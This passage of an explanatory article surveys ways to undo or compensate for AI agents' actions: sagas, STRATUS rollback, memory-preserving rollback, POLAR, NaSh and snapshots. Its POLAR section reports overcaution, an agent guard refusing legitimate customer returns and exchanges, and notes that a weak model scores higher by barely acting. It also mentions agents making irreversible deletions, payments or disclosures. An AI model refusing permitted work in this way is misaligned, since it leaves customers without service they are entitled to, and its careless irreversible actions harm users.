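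The registry's R1 label for Git commits is wrong when the commit is made during a merge, which combines two versions of a project. When an agent made such a commit, undoing it restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was in progress.

In SQLite, a widely used database program, undoing an agent's action could delete someone else's work. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, but the new row was gone. A test that compared only the state before the agent's action with the state after the undo would have counted this as a success.

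For changes to individual values, a safer method is to make the reversal conditional. If the agent changed a refund from 40 to 400 dollars, the command to reverse it could be:

`UPDATE refunds SET amount = 40 WHERE order_id = 'A173' AND amount = 400`

If someone has already corrected the amount to 45, the condition fails and the command changes nothing. In the tests, these commands restored the old value when only other rows had changed, and did not overwrite later corrections.

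Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for faults, so the results don't show how often restoration fails in ordinary use. They also made the changes one after another, so they didn't test what happens when a colleague saves her work between the check and the restoration. That work could still be lost. The classifier doesn't make backups or restore anything, so a company that relies on an R1 label has to build and test the backup and restoration system.

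### Cancelling in reverse order

Exact restoration isn't possible when the agent has booked a hotel with another company, but cancellation may be. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to organise such cancellations in 1987, which they called a saga. It divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step *j* fails, the system runs

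Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents. In its example, an agent books a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. The agent can then replan the affected part. Chang and Geng describe a failed saga as a return to the original state, but their example includes cancellation fees, so the traveller may end up with less money than before.

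The order of the steps affects how much she loses. Suppose a flight has a 2 percent chance of being unavailable and costs $250 to cancel, while a hotel has a 10 percent chance of being full and costs $20 to cancel. If the agent books the flight first, it pays the $250 fee when the flight succeeds and the hotel fails, an expected cost of

0.98 × 0.10 × $250 = $24.50

Booking the hotel first costs only 0.90 × 0.02 × $20, or 36 cents, on average. Zhai and colleagues likewise recommend leaving irreversible steps until the end, or giving tools more ways to cancel.

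A saga cancels earlier steps when a later step fails or a check rejects it. If the agent misreads the request and books a trip to Cologne, Minnesota, every booking may succeed, and nothing triggers the cancellations unless a check compares the plan with the request. The cancellations are also tool calls, so they can time out and need the same protection against duplicates as payments.

There is little evidence yet on how well SagaLLM works. Chang and Geng tried it on four scheduling problems, such as collecting wedding guests from an airport, and gave no success rates. The tests involved no real bookings to cancel. In one, a traffic alert arrived halfway through the day, and DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport when he was already there. SagaLLM addresses this kind of error by keeping a log of completed actions outside the model's context. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled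 the alert correctly, although by their own account the schedule from OpenAI's o1 also got everyone to the wedding on time.

Cancelling everything can waste good work, especially if the user has changed her mind about only one part. Zhai and colleagues propose going back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. If the traveller wants a different hotel in Cologne, the agent keeps the flight to Berlin, the hotel there and the train. In simulations with DeepSeek-V3, this rule gave results about as good as starting again, while throwing away 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

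### Undoing a failed repair and trying again

An agent can also use undo to explore. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems, where a failed repair can make the fault worse. Each attempt has four steps:

1. STRATUS locks the system so that only one of its agents can change anything, and records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. The harness puts each change on a stack, together with the earlier state of whatever it affected.
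3. STRATUS measures how serious the fault is now.
4. If the fault is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent works through the stack from the most recent change to the first.

The measure of seriousness is a weighted sum,

μ = w₁*A* + w₂*V* + w₃*L*

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. A repair may raise μ temporarily. In one example, it goes from 15 to 22 while the agent restarts a service and ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, a faulty update takes it from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the state in which it was 15.

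This works only if every change has an undo. STRATUS therefore rejects commands that can't be undone, or replaces them with safer versions. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo by removing it. The table shows the results for 13 repair problems with GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
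| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying alone hardly helped, because each attempt started from the mess left by the last. The sample is small, but the difference between three and nine is large enough to take seriously. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems on a second benchmark, but this result is less convincing. In eight problems, it relied on the artificial faults disappearing when it restarted the affected parts, whereas many real faults would come back.

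The lock covers only STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer who changed the same setting during a repair could lose her work, like the colleague in the file tests. Evidence from real operations is also limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists four other agent systems that companies have used in production, but every report comes from the company that built the system.

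Undo can also make an agent repeat a mistake. If the harness restores the agent's context along with the environment, the agent loses its record of what went wrong and will probably make the same error again, unless the error was due to chance.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, store the agent's lessons outside the part that the harness restores, so that a rollback does not erase them. They have to separate lessons from claims about the present. Suppose an agent finds a key in a drawer, picks it up and later returns to a point before it did so. "The key is in the drawer" is still useful, but "I have the key" is now false. With DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the full method succeeded in 76.8 percent of tasks, compared with 69.4 percent when it restored the environment without keeping lessons and 70.5 percent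 when it kept lessons without restoring anything.

### Searching for an inverse before acting

STRATUS has an undo ready for each change but decides afterwards whether to use it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use the existence of an undo to decide whether the agent may act at all. A person first writes down which tools can reverse which others, under what conditions and at what loss. When the agent proposes a state-changing call, POLAR looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse it, checks their conditions against the current database and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores about 1, a compensating action somewhat less and an irreversible step 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

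φ = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

If φ is below 0.80, or POLAR finds no sequence, it refuses the call. A sequence with steps of 1, 0.99 and 0.81 passes, but adding one irreversible step reduces φ to zero.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three areas of customer service. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks. On retail tasks, the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR blocked 150 of the model's attempts to return delivered items and 103 to exchange them, though customers may well have wanted many of these returns and exchanges.

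Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding inverses. In one test, the researchers allowed only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Apparently, a weak model that often makes wrong changes can score higher by making very few changes.

The task scores don't measure harm, so POLAR may have prevented some expensive mistakes without scoring higher. But a refund is supposed to leave the shop with less money, and a shop that refused every irreversible call couldn't refund its customers. Irreversibility is a better reason to check a call than to refuse it, and Reversibility Classes treats R4 calls that way.

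### Building undo into the tools

These methods can use only the undo that the tools already offer. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose building more undo into the tools themselves in *NaSh*, a design for a command line that takes requests in ordinary language. They have published no test results for it.

A common way to make file changes reversible is to keep the new versions in a separate layer until the user accepts them. Other programs can't use the new files until then, and once the user accepts, the old ones are gone. NaSh instead changes the real files immediately and keeps the old versions in a separate layer, so the user can work normally and undo a command weeks later. Making a change permanent means deleting the old versions, which NaSh could do automatically when the disk fills up.

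Each file would also have a version number, so NaSh could warn a user whose undo would erase a later change. Some conflicts don't show up in a single file. If one command installs a program and another installs an add-on for it, undoing only the first leaves an add-on that doesn't work.

For actions on other companies' systems, Gyawali and colleagues suggest that each service provide a way to undo every call that can be undone, and state the deadline for undoing it in the reply to the call. If an airline allows cancellation for 24 hours and a hotel for 48, a travel site that books both would tell the agent that it has 24 hours to undo the trip. Some services might reverse the action but keep the payment.

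The 48-hour delay that Railway now applies to every deletion is a simple version of this idea. Customers can recover their data without having saved a copy or worked out a compensating action, but only if someone notices the mistake within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed within minutes, but a missing folder of old invoices might go unnoticed until someone prepares the annual accounts.

Companies can also buy snapshots as a service. According to IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026), the security company Rubrik introduced a "rewind" in August 2025 that reverses an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. Devvret Rishi, who manages the company's AI products, warned that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo. Restoring a snapshot of the shop's database doesn't bring back money the agent has paid, and it may remove the record of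 the payment and lead the agent to pay again.

### Does easy undo lead to carelessness?

An agent, or the person supervising it, may take less care if mistakes seem cheap. Suppose undo recovers a share *u* of the losses from errors. It still reduces the total loss unless errors become more than

1 / (1 − *u*)

times as frequent. If undo recovers 90 percent of losses, carelessness would have to increase errors tenfold to cancel the benefit. If it recovers half, doubling the errors is enough. For a payment that the shop can't get back, *u* is close to zero, so any extra carelessness is simply a loss. The main danger is therefore that habits formed with reversible actions carry over to irreversible ones.

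None of the tests of these systems measured carelessness directly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, STRATUS needed at least one retry on more than 80 percent of the problems and at least five on more than 30 percent. The version limited to one attempt also solved only two of the 13 problems, so there is no sign that undo made first attempts worse, though 13 problems are too few to reveal a small effect.

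Frequent undoing can do harm in other ways. Yu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, GA-Rollback, which went back to an earlier point about three times per task. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback succeeded in 53.5 percent of the ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 67.9 percent for a plain ReAct loop with no undo. Yu and colleagues' method went back less than once per task on average. In their method, the agent can only request a return, and a reviewer (another call to the same model) decides whether one is needed.

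A company could limit undos in a similar way and record how often its agent's first attempt is right. If that rate falls after the company introduces undo, the agent or its users may be relying on undo too much. The company should also keep stricter checks on payments and messages, even if undo works well for files.

### Disclosure

Waghmare and Sufi don't let a company lower the class of an action that deliberately sends information to outsiders, whatever backups it keeps, because a backup can't make someone forget what they have read. Suppose a shop's agent makes a folder of customer records public for ten minutes. The shop can restore the old access settings exactly, but it can't take back copies that strangers have made. If the access log has no record of anyone opening the folder, that would be better evidence that the records stayed private than the restored settings.

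Safeguards against disclosure have to work before the information leaves. Gyawali and colleagues suggest tracking which private files contributed to an outgoing request, so the user can see when a harmless-looking web address contains a password. To avoid constant prompts, their design would postpone each outgoing request and everything that depends on its result, continue with other work, and ask the user only when nothing else is left. In one data-analysis task, they expect this to combine four requests into a single prompt.

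Delay works for messages too, because an unsent message hasn't disclosed anything. But a customer asking about a broken parcel won't wait 48 hours for a reply. The shop could send ordinary replies after a minute and hold any message with an attachment until an employee has opened it.
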